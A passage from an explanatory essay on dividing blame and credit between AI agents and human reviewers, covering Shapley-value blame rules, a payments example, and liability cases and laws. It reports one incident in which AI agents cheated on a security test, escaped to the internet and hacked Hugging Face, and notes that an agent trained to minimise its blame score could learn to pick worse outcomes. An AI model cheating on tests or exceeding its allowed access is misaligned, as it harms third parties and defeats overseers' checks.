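A party can also do better than its standard. If the agent had erred on only 0.5% of payments, 25 wrong payments would have gone out, compared with 20 if both parties had exactly met their standards. The formula divides the difference of 5 into −17.5 for the agent and 22.5 for the reviewer. The company would have to decide whether to assign a party that beats its standard a negative share, which partly hides the reviewer's shortfall in the total, or a share of zero.

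### Who counts as a party

The reviewer's share of 45 assumes that the reviewer was the one who could have raised the catch rate to 80%. If the rate fell only because the manager doubled the caseload, the company can replace the reviewer with the manager in the calculation. Restoring the old caseload would have prevented 60 wrong payments, so the calculation is the same and the company assigns the 45 to the manager.

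If both had some influence, the company can include both. Suppose the old caseload alone would have raised the catch rate to 70%, more careful work alone to 60%, and the two together to 80%. With three parties, there are six orders to average. The table shows the result and two other possibilities.

| How the catch rate could have reached 80% | Agent | Manager | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the manager could affect it | 35 | 45 | 0 |
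| The manager and the reviewer could each raise it part of the way | 35 | 30 | 15 |
| Either could have restored it alone | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| It needed both | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The agent's share varies from 30 to 40, although its work is the same in every row. If the company treated the manager and the reviewer as a single human party, the agent's share would always be 35. Counting people separately rather than together can therefore change how much responsibility is assigned to the agent.

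Leaving a party out of the calculation shifts its share of the loss to the parties that remain. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) shows this with simulated agents that handle payment problems for a merchant. The agents were fixed programs, not language models, so Sharma could replay each case exactly. Of 545 failures with a known cause, 365 came from faulty messages between financial systems and 180 from the agent's own decisions. A method that could vary only the agent's steps attributed all 545 to the agent and charged it with $114,383 of losses that the messages had caused. Sharma points out that no experiment using this method could have shown otherwise, because the method could not identify a message as a cause.

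In one case, a customer's payment went through, but the message confirming it got lost, and another system received its messages in the wrong order. The agent kept checking, saw no confirmation and passed the case on, which cost the merchant $28. Repairing either fault would have prevented the loss, so the Shapley value assigns $14 to each. The method that considers only the agent's steps assigned the whole $28 to the agent for not shipping the goods immediately, though it had no evidence that the customer had paid. The payments company would make a similar mistake if an old account number came from a neglected supplier database and the company left out whoever maintains that database.

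The four axioms give a unique answer only after somebody has chosen the baseline and the parties, and the moral judgement lies in making those choices. A company can protect the manager by leaving the manager out of the parties, and a provider can protect its agent by arguing that reviewers should catch everything. Both can truthfully say they used the only formula that satisfies the axioms.

### Five rules for dividing blame

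Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the Shapley value with four other rules. They define the total to divide as the shortfall from the best performance that all the parties could have achieved together. The value of a coalition is the most that its members could have improved the result while everyone else behaved as before. The five rules are:

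- Marginal contribution: each party's blame is the amount that it could have prevented alone.
- Shapley value: each party's blame is its average marginal contribution over all orders.
- Banzhaf index: each party's blame is its average marginal contribution over all coalitions of the others, with every coalition counting equally.
- Max-efficient rationality: the analyst assigns as much blame as possible without blaming any party or group for more than it could have prevented by itself.
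- Average participation, which the three researchers propose: the analyst splits what each coalition could have prevented equally among the members that matter, then averages over all coalitions. A party matters if it would add something to at least one coalition.

The payments case shows some of the differences, and a variation on Asha and Ben's job shows others. Suppose Asha, Ben and a third reviewer, Carla, look at every payment, and the company stops a payment if any two of them refuse it. In one month, all three approve 60 wrong payments. None of them could have stopped these payments alone, but any two could have.

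| Rule | Agent | Reviewer | Total, out of 80 avoidable | Asha, Ben and Carla, each | Total, out of 60 avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 50 | 60 | 110 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 35 | 45 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Banzhaf index | 35 | 45 | 80 | 30 | 90 |
| Max-efficient rationality | 20 to 50 | 30 to 60 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average participation | 30 | 33 | 63 | 11 | 34 |

Marginal contribution assigns too much blame when either party could have prevented the same harm, and none when preventing it required cooperation. The Banzhaf index always agrees with the Shapley value for two parties, but with three or more it can assign too much blame, as it does here by assigning blame for 90 wrong payments when there were only 60. Max-efficient rationality never assigns too much blame, but it assigns none to the three reviewers because none of them could have stopped a payment alone.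 In the payments case this method doesn't determine a single split, so the company would need another rule to choose one.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation. Four agents moved through a network, and the group earned a reward when enough of them chose the lower path, but all four always chose the upper one. When any one agent could have earned the reward by switching, marginal contribution assigned too much blame. When at least two had to switch, marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much. As more agents had to switch, average participation assigned much less blame, while the total blame assigned by the Shapley value stayed the same.

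The Shapley value therefore seems the best of the five for failures that needed several people's cooperation to prevent. It assigns Asha blame for 20 payments that she could not have stopped alone. She might reasonably object to paying for them, but otherwise three careless reviewers would each escape blame because the other two were also careless.

All five rules, as the researchers define them, judge conduct only by its results. The researchers acknowledge that this is a problem, using the example of two drivers who crash at a junction. One ignored a stop sign but could not have avoided the crash by acting differently. The other was driving below the speed limit and would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A rule based only on results puts more blame on the second driver, who obeyed the law. In the payments case, the company's agreed standards reduce this problem because they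 limit what the company can expect of each party.

### When better performance brings more blame

Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose a condition called performance monotonicity. A party's blame should not rise if it changes its behaviour, no one else does, and the joint result is at least as good as before. The Shapley value does not satisfy this condition. Their counterexample has two agents, each choosing action 0, 1 or 2. The table shows the agents' joint reward.

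| | Agent 2 chooses 0 | Agent 2 chooses 1 | Agent 2 chooses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 chooses 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 chooses 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 chooses 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

If both choose action 0, they earn nothing and fall 2 short of the best result. Either could have earned them the full 2 by switching to action 2, so the Shapley value assigns each a blame of 1.

If agent 1 instead chooses 1 and agent 2 still chooses 0, the reward rises to 0.9 and the shortfall falls to 1.1. But the reward is now 0.9 whatever agent 2 does, so agent 1 gets all the blame. Its blame rises from 1 to 1.1 even though it has performed better.

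Suppose an agent handling payments can't read an account number. If it leaves the field blank, an attentive reviewer will look the number up, but an inattentive one will let the payment fail. If the agent enters a plausible guess, it will sometimes be right, but when it's wrong, the reviewer will see nothing to correct. With an inattentive reviewer, guessing produces better results than leaving the field blank. It also makes the agent solely responsible for the errors that remain.

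One could argue that the agent deserves the extra blame because it took away the reviewer's chance to help. But if a provider trained the agent to minimise its Shapley blame, the agent could learn to choose the worse result.

Changing the formula can't fully solve this problem, because the three researchers prove that no rule can satisfy performance monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry and the requirement that parties who contribute nothing to the shortfall get no blame. Marginal contribution satisfies performance monotonicity but not efficiency. Average participation satisfies a weaker version of performance monotonicity, which applies only when the change in behaviour doesn't alter which parties matter. That condition fails in the counterexample because agent 2 stops mattering, but average participation still happens to reduce agent 1's blame from 1 to 0.73.

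They also tested the rules in a simulation in which one agent steered a figure across a grid and a second agent could override its moves for a small penalty. The second agent planned its overrides using an estimate of how often the first would move well, and the pair did best when the estimate was right. The second agent also got the least blame with a correct estimate under marginal contribution and average participation, but under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index it could get less blame by acting on a wrong one.

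The problem doesn't arise in the simple version of the payments case. If *e*₀ and *c*₀ are the agreed error rate and catch rate, the agent's Shapley share is:

*N* × (*e* − *e*₀) × [1 − (*c* + *c*₀) / 2]

This always falls when the agent's error rate, *e*, falls. The difference arises because the company compares each party with a fixed standard, and because the agent's behaviour doesn't affect how many of its errors the reviewer can catch. The second condition fails if the agent starts to guess where it used to leave blanks.

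### Blame under uncertainty

The calculations so far assume that the analyst knows how each party behaves, but in practice the analyst has only estimates. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a safeguard called Blackstone consistency, after the English judge William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. It requires that no party get more blame when the analyst relies on estimates than it would if the analyst knew everyone's behaviour.

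To meet the condition, the analyst calculates a party's blame under every pattern of behaviour that the evidence allows and assigns that party the lowest figure. The analyst repeats this separately for every other party.

Suppose the payments company knows that 100 wrong payments went out but has lost some records of corrections. It knows only that the agent's error rate was between 1.6% and 2.5%, so the catch rate was between 37.5% and 60%.

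| | Agent's share | Reviewer's share | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent erred on 1.6% and the reviewer caught 37.5% | 25 | 55 | 80 |
| If the agent erred on 2.5% and the reviewer caught 60% | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Blackstone-consistent blame | 25 | 35 | 60 |

The company would assign 25 of the avoidable wrong payments to the agent and 35 to the reviewer. It would leave another 20 unassigned because of the missing records, along with the 20 wrong payments that the standards allow.

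The researchers compared this approach with two simpler ones. The first treats the analyst's best estimate of everyone's behaviour as correct. In their simulations, it typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The second assumes that the parties performed as well together as the evidence allows. It never assigned too much blame in total, but it could still assign too much to an individual agent. The Blackstone-consistent version of the Shapley value did not assign too much blame to any agent, but it assigned less blame in total as the uncertainty grew.

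They also compared Blackstone-consistent versions of all five rules. Average participation came closest to the blame it would have assigned with full knowledge, while the Shapley value assigned more blame in total. Marginal contribution and max-efficient rationality assigned no blame even when uncertainty was fairly small. In general, rules that assigned more blame were less robust to uncertainty.

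The researchers warn that too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. The parties also often control the evidence. If the provider decides which logs to keep, it can lower its agent's blame by keeping fewer of them. In response, the company could give the benefit of the doubt only to parties that kept the records it asked for.

Even with complete records, the shares will vary by chance. If the agent errs on an average of 2% of 10,000 monthly payments, it will usually make between about 170 and 230 errors a month, so the shares will change even when nobody's performance does. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) calculates the average and variance of each party's share in a similar problem, where the parties contribute random samples of data. The company could do the same over several months before drawing conclusions from a change of a few payments.

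### The cost of the calculation

The Shapley formula requires a value for every coalition, and *n* parties can form 2ⁿ coalitions, counting the empty one. That means 4 for two parties, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. The usual shortcut is to sample some of the possible orders at random and average over those. *Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (2026) gives a limit on the error. If no marginal contribution is larger than *R* in either direction, then with *K* sampled orders:

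P(error ≥ *δ*) ≤ 2 exp(−*Kδ*² / 2*R*²)

About 3,000 sampled orders are always enough to estimate one party's share of 100 wrong payments to within 5, with 95% confidence, regardless of the number of parties. But each order requires a value for every coalition formed along the way, so sampling that many orders takes less work than an exact calculation only when there are more than about 15 parties. The payments company has three or four parties, so it can calculate the shares exactly.

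The calculation can also be fast when the analyst has a working model of the parties. In Triantafyllou and colleagues' simulation with four agents, an ordinary laptop took about 2 seconds to calculate the Shapley blame when everyone's behaviour was known, and about 92 seconds for the Blackstone-consistent version. Weinberg (2025) reports in *MACIE* that a tool that uses sampling to explain the behaviour of groups of simulated agents took an average of 0.79 seconds per dataset.

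### Coalitions that never happened

In real organisations, the harder problem is that most of the coalitions never existed. The payments company has never seen an agent that errs on 1% of payments work with a reviewer who catches 50% of errors. Its figure of 50 wrong payments for that pairing comes from a formula that assumes the catch rate wouldn't change. Suppose that, with fewer errors to find, the overloaded reviewer would become less attentive and catch only 40%. The agent's improvement alone would then have prevented 40 wrong payments instead of 50. Its share would fall from 35 to 30, and the reviewer's would rise from 45 to 50. The company could check by using a more accurate version of the agent for a month, but the trial would cost money and settle a difference of only five payments.

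When only AI agents produced the outcome, an analyst can simulate the missing coalitions by replaying the run. *Causal Agent Replay* treats each step as a party. For each coalition, it keeps the coalition's steps unchanged, has the model redo the others, and counts how often the run still fails.

The Shapley value helps when a failure requires two bad steps. If the analyst tests one step at a time and leaves the other as it was, each step looks fully responsible. If the analyst redoes the other step as well, each can look irrelevant. The Shapley value assigns each step half the responsibility. In a synthetic test with simulated tools, two of three steps caused the failure together. The method assigned those two steps 0.44 and 0.45 and the third roughly 0. The shares added up to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91.

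*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) also combines Shapley values with causal inference to divide responsibility among language-model agents. But Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, object to rerunning such teams at all. Removing one agent changes what later agents read, so the rerun may differ from the original for reasons unrelated to the removed agent's work. A contribution also depends on where it comes in the sequence and who uses it, which a list of coalition members doesn't show.

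Their alternative uses only the run that actually happened. A language model traces each scored part of the final output back through the statements that supported it and notes which agents produced them. If one agent found the key evidence and another wrote the answer from it, they share the credit equally. A third agent that wrote a summary nobody used gets no credit. On medical questions answered by three agents, this method needed 85.7% fewer model calls than testing every coalition, and its ranking of the agents correlated at 0.814 with the ranking from the full calculation.

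The method depends on the language model's judgement about which statements support which, and the researchers don't claim there is only one correct way to connect them. They also found agents that contributed little to the content but whose failure would have done a lot of damage. A payments reviewer would often be in that position. Someone who carefully reads and approves a correct draft adds no content, so a method that traces content would probably give them no credit for checking it.

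The company may not need shares if it only wants to prevent the next loss. Sharma tested the Shapley value on payment failures against a search for the smallest set of faults whose repair would remove the loss. Both methods identified the cause correctly every time, but the search took an average of 2.3 replays per case and the Shapley calculation took 280.1. If restoring the old caseload would by itself prevent 60 wrong payments a month, the company can do that without deciding whether the manager's share is 45 or 25.

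## How courts and statutes divide liability

A company can restore the old caseload without deciding anyone's share of responsibility, but someone who has suffered a loss may need a court to decide who pays and how much. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation. The rules vary by country and, within the US, by state, and a court usually applies several rules together.

### The rules available to a court

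- Fault: a party is liable if it failed to take reasonable care and this caused the harm. Courts usually start with the but-for test to decide what caused it.
- Strict product liability: a manufacturer is liable if a defect in its product caused the harm, even if it was careful.
- Vicarious liability: an employer is liable for harm that its workers wrongfully cause in the course of their jobs.
- Comparative fault: the court reduces the victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault. Some US states award nothing if that share is more than half.
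- Several liability: each defendant pays only its own share.
- Joint and several liability: the victim can collect the full amount from any liable defendant. A defendant that pays more than its share can then claim the excess from the others, which lawyers call a contribution claim.

Vicarious liability gives the payments reviewer some protection. If the reviewer carelessly approves a wrong payment and an outsider sues, the company normally pays, though the reviewer may still lose a bonus or a job. The rule was made for workers who can commit a legal wrong, so it fits the AI agent less well. Courts have instead tended to treat an AI system's output as the company's own conduct.

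Suppose the company also pays bills for a client, and one wrong payment loses 900,000 of the client's money. A court holds both the provider and the deployer liable and assigns one third of the responsibility to the provider and two thirds to the deployer. The deployer is insolvent and can pay nothing.

| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Provider pays the client | 300,000 | 900,000 |
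| Deployer pays the client | 0 | 0 |
| Client recovers | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Client's remaining loss | 600,000 | 0 |
| Provider's contribution claim | None | 600,000, but worthless |

Under several liability, the provider pays 9,000 for each percentage point of responsibility assigned to it. Under joint and several liability, it pays the full 900,000 whether its share is 10% or 90%, because nobody else can pay. Its share would affect what it pays only if the deployer had money.

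Several liability lets a provider sell to deployers that couldn't pay for the harm they might do, and leaves the victims with the loss. Joint and several liability gives the provider a reason to insist that its customers carry insurance, but a provider with 1% of the responsibility may have to pay all the damages. California compromises in most fault claims by making defendants jointly and severally liable for economic losses, such as a client's lost money, but only severally liable for noneconomic harms such as pain and suffering.

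### Benavides v. Tesla

A federal jury in Florida had to divide responsibility between a driver and the maker of a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer and control the car's speed, but the driver was supposed to watch the road. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to find it. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

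In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. Compensation for both victims came to about $129 million. Florida abolished joint and several liability for most such cases in 2006, so Tesla owed only its own share, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) puts at about $43 million. Under the older rule, the victims could have claimed the full $129 million from Tesla. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

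The jury assigned its 33% to Tesla as a company, not to Autopilot. McGee had already settled with the victims, but Florida law lets a jury assign fault to people who are no longer part of the lawsuit. Without that rule, Tesla would have been the only party left to assign fault to. As with the Shapley value, the shares depend on who counts as a party.

In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, supported by Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief on 9 July asking the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That limit would help Tesla only if the court applied it to Tesla's share of the compensatory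 damages. Three times Tesla's $43 million share is $129 million, but three times the full compensatory damages would be $387 million, well above the actual award. Tesla's 33% share could therefore affect the punitive damages as well.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the punitive award has no basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That does not seem to follow, because the percentages divide only the compensation. Punitive damages depend on how badly a defendant behaved, and a party with a third of the responsibility can have behaved very badly. The foundation's more relevant argument is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group that supports Tesla, lists the appeal as pending on its page *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), where the latest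 case update is dated 9 July 2026.

### "Users can check for themselves"

Tesla could point to a driver who was supposed to be watching. Google tried a similar defence in Munich, where two publishers sued over its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above search results. According to the judgment of 28 May (LG München I, 2026), when someone searched for one publisher's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding the German word for "scam", and the overview then confirmed that there were signs of fraud. It also linked the publishers to dubious companies they had no connection with, which none of the websites it cited had done.

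Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. The court accepted that users might be able to check, but held that this doesn't release a company from liability for a false statement. It compared users to people who read only the front page of a newspaper. The overview was a complete answer with no warning that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check all the links.

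The court attributed the whole statement to Google because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. It also worried about leaving the publishers without a remedy, since they couldn't sue the cited websites, which had never made the false claims. The judgment is an interim injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. Damages were not at issue, and German law doesn't require fault for an order of this kind. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported on 15 June that Google was set to appeal.

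Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court ruled for Google in a trademark case over AI Overviews that had pointed users to cheaper imitations of branded perfumes. As SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains, the text stayed close to the linked search results, and the court held that users would see it as search information and not as Google's own advertising. SKW Schwarz thinks the two rulings are compatible. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) sees a sharper conflict and leans towards the Berlin court's approach, warning that attributing every answer to the provider could greatly expand liability and encourage excessive filtering.

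A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar defence in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, but the airline's policy required him to apply beforehand. According to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found the airline negligent and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars. Business Law Today notes that the airline was liable even though the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, because customers can't be expected to check one page against another.

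Schneier (2026) gives an economic reason for such decisions in *AI and Liability*. If companies were liable for their staff's mistakes but not their AI systems', they could avoid liability by replacing staff with AI.

These rulings protect people who had no duty to check. Google's users owed the publishers nothing, and Moffatt had no duty to review Air Canada's website. The payments reviewer is different because checking is the reviewer's job. The company couldn't tell a client to look for wrong payments, but the provider could argue that the company had promised to review every draft. Their contract may specify who bears the loss. However, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes a warning from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz that such agreements don't bind consumers or regulators.

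The provider may also be directly liable to outsiders. PYMNTS describes a US case against Workday, whose software screens job applicants. The court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that the software acted as an agent of the employers, so Workday could be liable as well as its customers. At this early stage, the court decided only whether the case could continue, not whether Workday had discriminated.

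### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive keeps manufacturers liable for defects regardless of fault and expressly covers software, including AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive wouldn't cover the 900,000. Only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property or lost data. It excludes purely financial losses, as well as property and data used only for work. A better example is a hospital whose AI agent prepares prescriptions for a pharmacist to approve. The agent enters ten times the right dose, the pharmacist misses the error, and the patient is injured.

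The patient has to prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the patient presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate.
- If the provider fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
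- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
- If the product was defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the patient has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes what the patient has shown to be likely.

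The provider can rebut any of these presumptions. The presumption about disclosure has the opposite effect to Blackstone consistency, under which missing evidence lowers a party's blame. But the duty to disclose covers only evidence at the provider's disposal, so a provider that never kept a log may have nothing to disclose.

The directive also prevents the provider from using the pharmacist's mistake to reduce the patient's compensation. If a defect and a third party's act or omission together cause the harm, the manufacturer still owes the full amount. It can then seek a contribution from the hospital if national law allows. Manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable. A bystander in a case like Benavides could therefore recover full compensation from a manufacturer whose product was defective, even if the driver was mostly to blame. Only fault by the victim,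 or by someone for whom the victim is responsible, can reduce the compensation.

### Oversight duties and California's bar on blaming the AI

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, including by understanding a system's limits, staying aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, overriding its output and stopping it. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties start on the same delayed dates as the Act's logging rules, in December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the system.

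If the duties applied to the payments company, it would struggle to show that a reviewer with 58 seconds per payment had the necessary support. But a breach doesn't automatically entitle anyone to compensation. The Munich court observed that the Act gives affected people only a right to complain to a regulator, in addition to their existing legal remedies. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on fault-based claims involving AI but withdrew it in 2025. A provider's breach can still trigger the presumption of a defect in a product liability case. A victim of a deployer's breach generally has to rely on national law.

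California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar position in a Stanford white paper, that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap.

AB 316 leaves part of the liability gap open because defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, and present evidence that someone else was at fault. A provider that can't blame its agent has more reason to blame the human reviewer, so the statute doesn't remove the moral crumple zone. Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 is written for a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, while the AI Act's division between providers and deployers leaves gaps when an agent behaves in ways its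 designers didn't anticipate. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require systems for tracing what agents did before courts have to improvise.

### Shapley shares in tort

None of these rules gives a court a formula for the percentages. The economists Pierre Dehez and Samuel Ferey derived one from the Shapley value in *How to Share Joint Liability* (2013). In their model, several parties act wrongly one after another, and each adds a loss that couldn't have happened without the earlier wrongs. The value of a coalition is the loss that would have occurred if only its members had acted wrongly. For three parties that add losses of *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃, the Shapley shares are:

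- First party: *d*₁ + *d*₂/2 + *d*₃/3
- Second party: *d*₂/2 + *d*₃/3
- Third party: *d*₃/3

The parties whose wrongs were necessary for an additional loss share it equally. Suppose a defect in the provider's agent causes it to send 60,000 to a fraudster. The deployer then ignores a warning from its bank, and the fraudster receives another 30,000. The provider's wrong alone would have caused a loss of 60,000, while the deployer's alone would have caused none. The provider therefore bears the first 60,000 and half of the other 30,000, for a total of 75,000, and the deployer bears the remaining 15,000.

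A court might consider ignoring the bank worse than the original defect. The formula allows for this by giving the parties different weights. If the deployer's conduct counts twice as much as the provider's, the deployer bears 20,000 of the second loss and the provider bears 10,000. In total, the provider then bears 70,000 and the deployer 20,000.

The weighted version is close to the advice in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law. It advises courts to separate the parts of a loss that have different causes, then divide each part among the parties who caused it according to their responsibility. But courts don't calculate Shapley values, and for many losses the calculation wouldn't help. If both parties' wrongs were necessary to cause the 900,000 loss, equal weights would give each party 450,000. The split of one third and two thirds follows only if the court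 has already decided that the deployer's conduct was twice as bad.

Courts also need less precision about causation. In the payments case, the chance that standard care would have caught one of the reviewer's missed errors is between 60% and 100%. A US civil court generally requires only that causation be more likely than not, and every figure in that range is above 50%, so it would treat the reviewer's lapse as a cause of the entire loss from that payment. If each of the 100 wrong payments led to a separate lawsuit, courts could reach that conclusion 100 times, even though standard care would have prevented only 60 of the payments. The all-or-nothing test is reasonable for a single claim, but it is a poor measure of how many wrong payments better reviewing would prevent.

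A Shapley calculation would also give the parties more to argue about. Each side could hire an expert to defend a different baseline or estimate what would have happened under combinations of conduct that never occurred. Jurors can consider the parties' conduct directly and don't have to explain their percentages. This is quicker, but nobody can tell from the Benavides verdict why Tesla's share was 33% and not 25% or 40%.

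### How far developers should be liable

In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for claims if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that agents will harm outsiders. Under a fault rule, a person injured by an agent recovers nothing from its provider if the provider took reasonable care. One argument for strict liability is that it would make the provider pay and give it a reason to look for improvements beyond the accepted standard of care. The provider is also the only party that can retrain the agent.

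Rossini argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Just Security, 2 December 2026) that important gaps in liability remain, especially for companies that develop AI models. Such a company can be several steps away from the harm, since the payments provider may have built its agent on another company's model. The client would then have to show that the model was at fault, rather than the provider's instructions or the deployer's supplier database. The EU directive reduces this problem for the injuries it covers because makers of defective components can be liable too. US claimants have no single rule of this kind.

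The case against a broad new rule is that existing law already handles most of these situations. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks tort law needs targeted refinements, not an overhaul. He argues that the distinctive problems arise only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties. The concern about third parties is presumably that a developer who pays for all of a system's harms but isn't paid for all of its benefits may decide not to offer it.

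Developers can also say that they don't control how customers use their products. The payments provider didn't double the caseload and may not have known about it. If it had to pay for every wrong payment with no claim against the deployer, the deployer would have less reason to keep the catch rate up. That is a good reason to allow contribution claims, but not to make the victim work out each party's share before being paid.

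British law on self-driving cars separates these questions. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured self-driving car causes a crash, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible. The think tank interface notes that UK law moves responsibility from drivers to manufacturers and software developers as vehicles become more autonomous, and proposes classifying AI agents by autonomy in a similar way. The payments agent would be harder to classify because its effective autonomy changed when the manager doubled the caseload, even though its software stayed the same.

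Gaps in liability law matter more if lawsuits are to replace regulation. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules, but that experts doubt US law covers agents that act against their developers' wishes. Congress is drafting bills. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, trying to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. There was an identifiable company to hold responsible in that case, but the Harvard researchers Farrar interviewed are more worried about dangerous systems with no accountable owner, which they compare to wolves in medieval English law.

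Even an identifiable developer may be unable to pay for a very large disaster. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three legal changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. In a 2024 paper, Weil explained that ordinary compensation fails here because a company has little financial reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. He proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes, so that the company pays for the risk while it still has money. A court would then have to estimate how likely the accident was to become a catastrophe, which is at least as difficult as dividing responsibility for an actual disaster.

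## Sharing credit for successes

When the company sets the reviewer's bonus or renews the provider's contract, it has to decide who gets credit for the 9,900 payments that go out correctly each month. As with blame, the answer depends on the baseline. When the company withheld the agent's drafts, the reviewer needed four minutes per payment and got 97% right. In a 160-hour month, the reviewer alone could prepare 2,400 payments, about 2,330 of them correctly, so the agent adds roughly 7,570 correct payments. But if the company would otherwise have hired enough equally accurate clerks to prepare all 10,000, they would have got 9,700 right. The agent then adds only 200, though it also saves the clerks' wages.

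### The achievement gap

Praise requires more than causing a good result. In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued that automation leaves people with fewer achievements at work. They called this an "achievement gap" and described it as the reverse of the responsibility gap. In their view, the size of an achievement depends on four things:

- how valuable the result is
- how far it came from the person's own actions and not from luck
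- how much effort, time and stress it cost
- whether the person acted voluntarily

A lottery winner causes their own wealth by buying a ticket, but it is hardly an achievement because the rest was luck.

Automation reduces people's effort and causal contribution almost by design, since companies buy it so that people can do less. A clerk who prepared 9,900 correct payments would have achieved something, but the reviewer made the difference in only 100 of them. The reviewer may therefore get little credit for the successes while still getting most of the blame for the failures.

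Daniel Tigard, who also denies that there is a responsibility gap, replied that there is no achievement gap in the same sense. Such a gap would require a success for which it seems right to praise someone, even though nobody deserves the praise. If machines do all the work, there is no human achievement to praise, and if a human supervisor does deserve praise, there is no gap. Tigard accepts that the loss of achievement at work is a real problem, but denies that it is a gap in responsibility.

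His distinction matters in practice. A supplier may go without compensation if nobody is held responsible for a wrong payment. When nobody earns praise for a correct payment, the only person who loses is the reviewer, whose job has become less rewarding, and the company can address that by changing the job.

Another objection is that the reviewer's job supports only a weak version of the achievement gap thesis. Scripter, in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, distinguishes the weak version, that automation may create some achievement gaps, from a strong version, that it may reduce the possibilities for achievement on balance. Supporting the strong version would also require counting what people can now achieve only with AI, which nobody can do by looking at one job.

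### How people credit an AI partner

He, Houde and Weisz (2025), in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, tested whether people give an AI as much credit as a colleague for the same work. They surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company, all of whom had used generative AI. Each participant imagined writing a text at work with a partner, randomly assigned to be either an AI system (77 participants) or a human colleague (78). Participants then rated how to divide the authorship if the partner had made various contributions, on a scale from −3 (the participant was the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to +3 (the partner was the sole author).

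| Partner's contribution | AI partner | Human partner | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 | Yes |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 | No |
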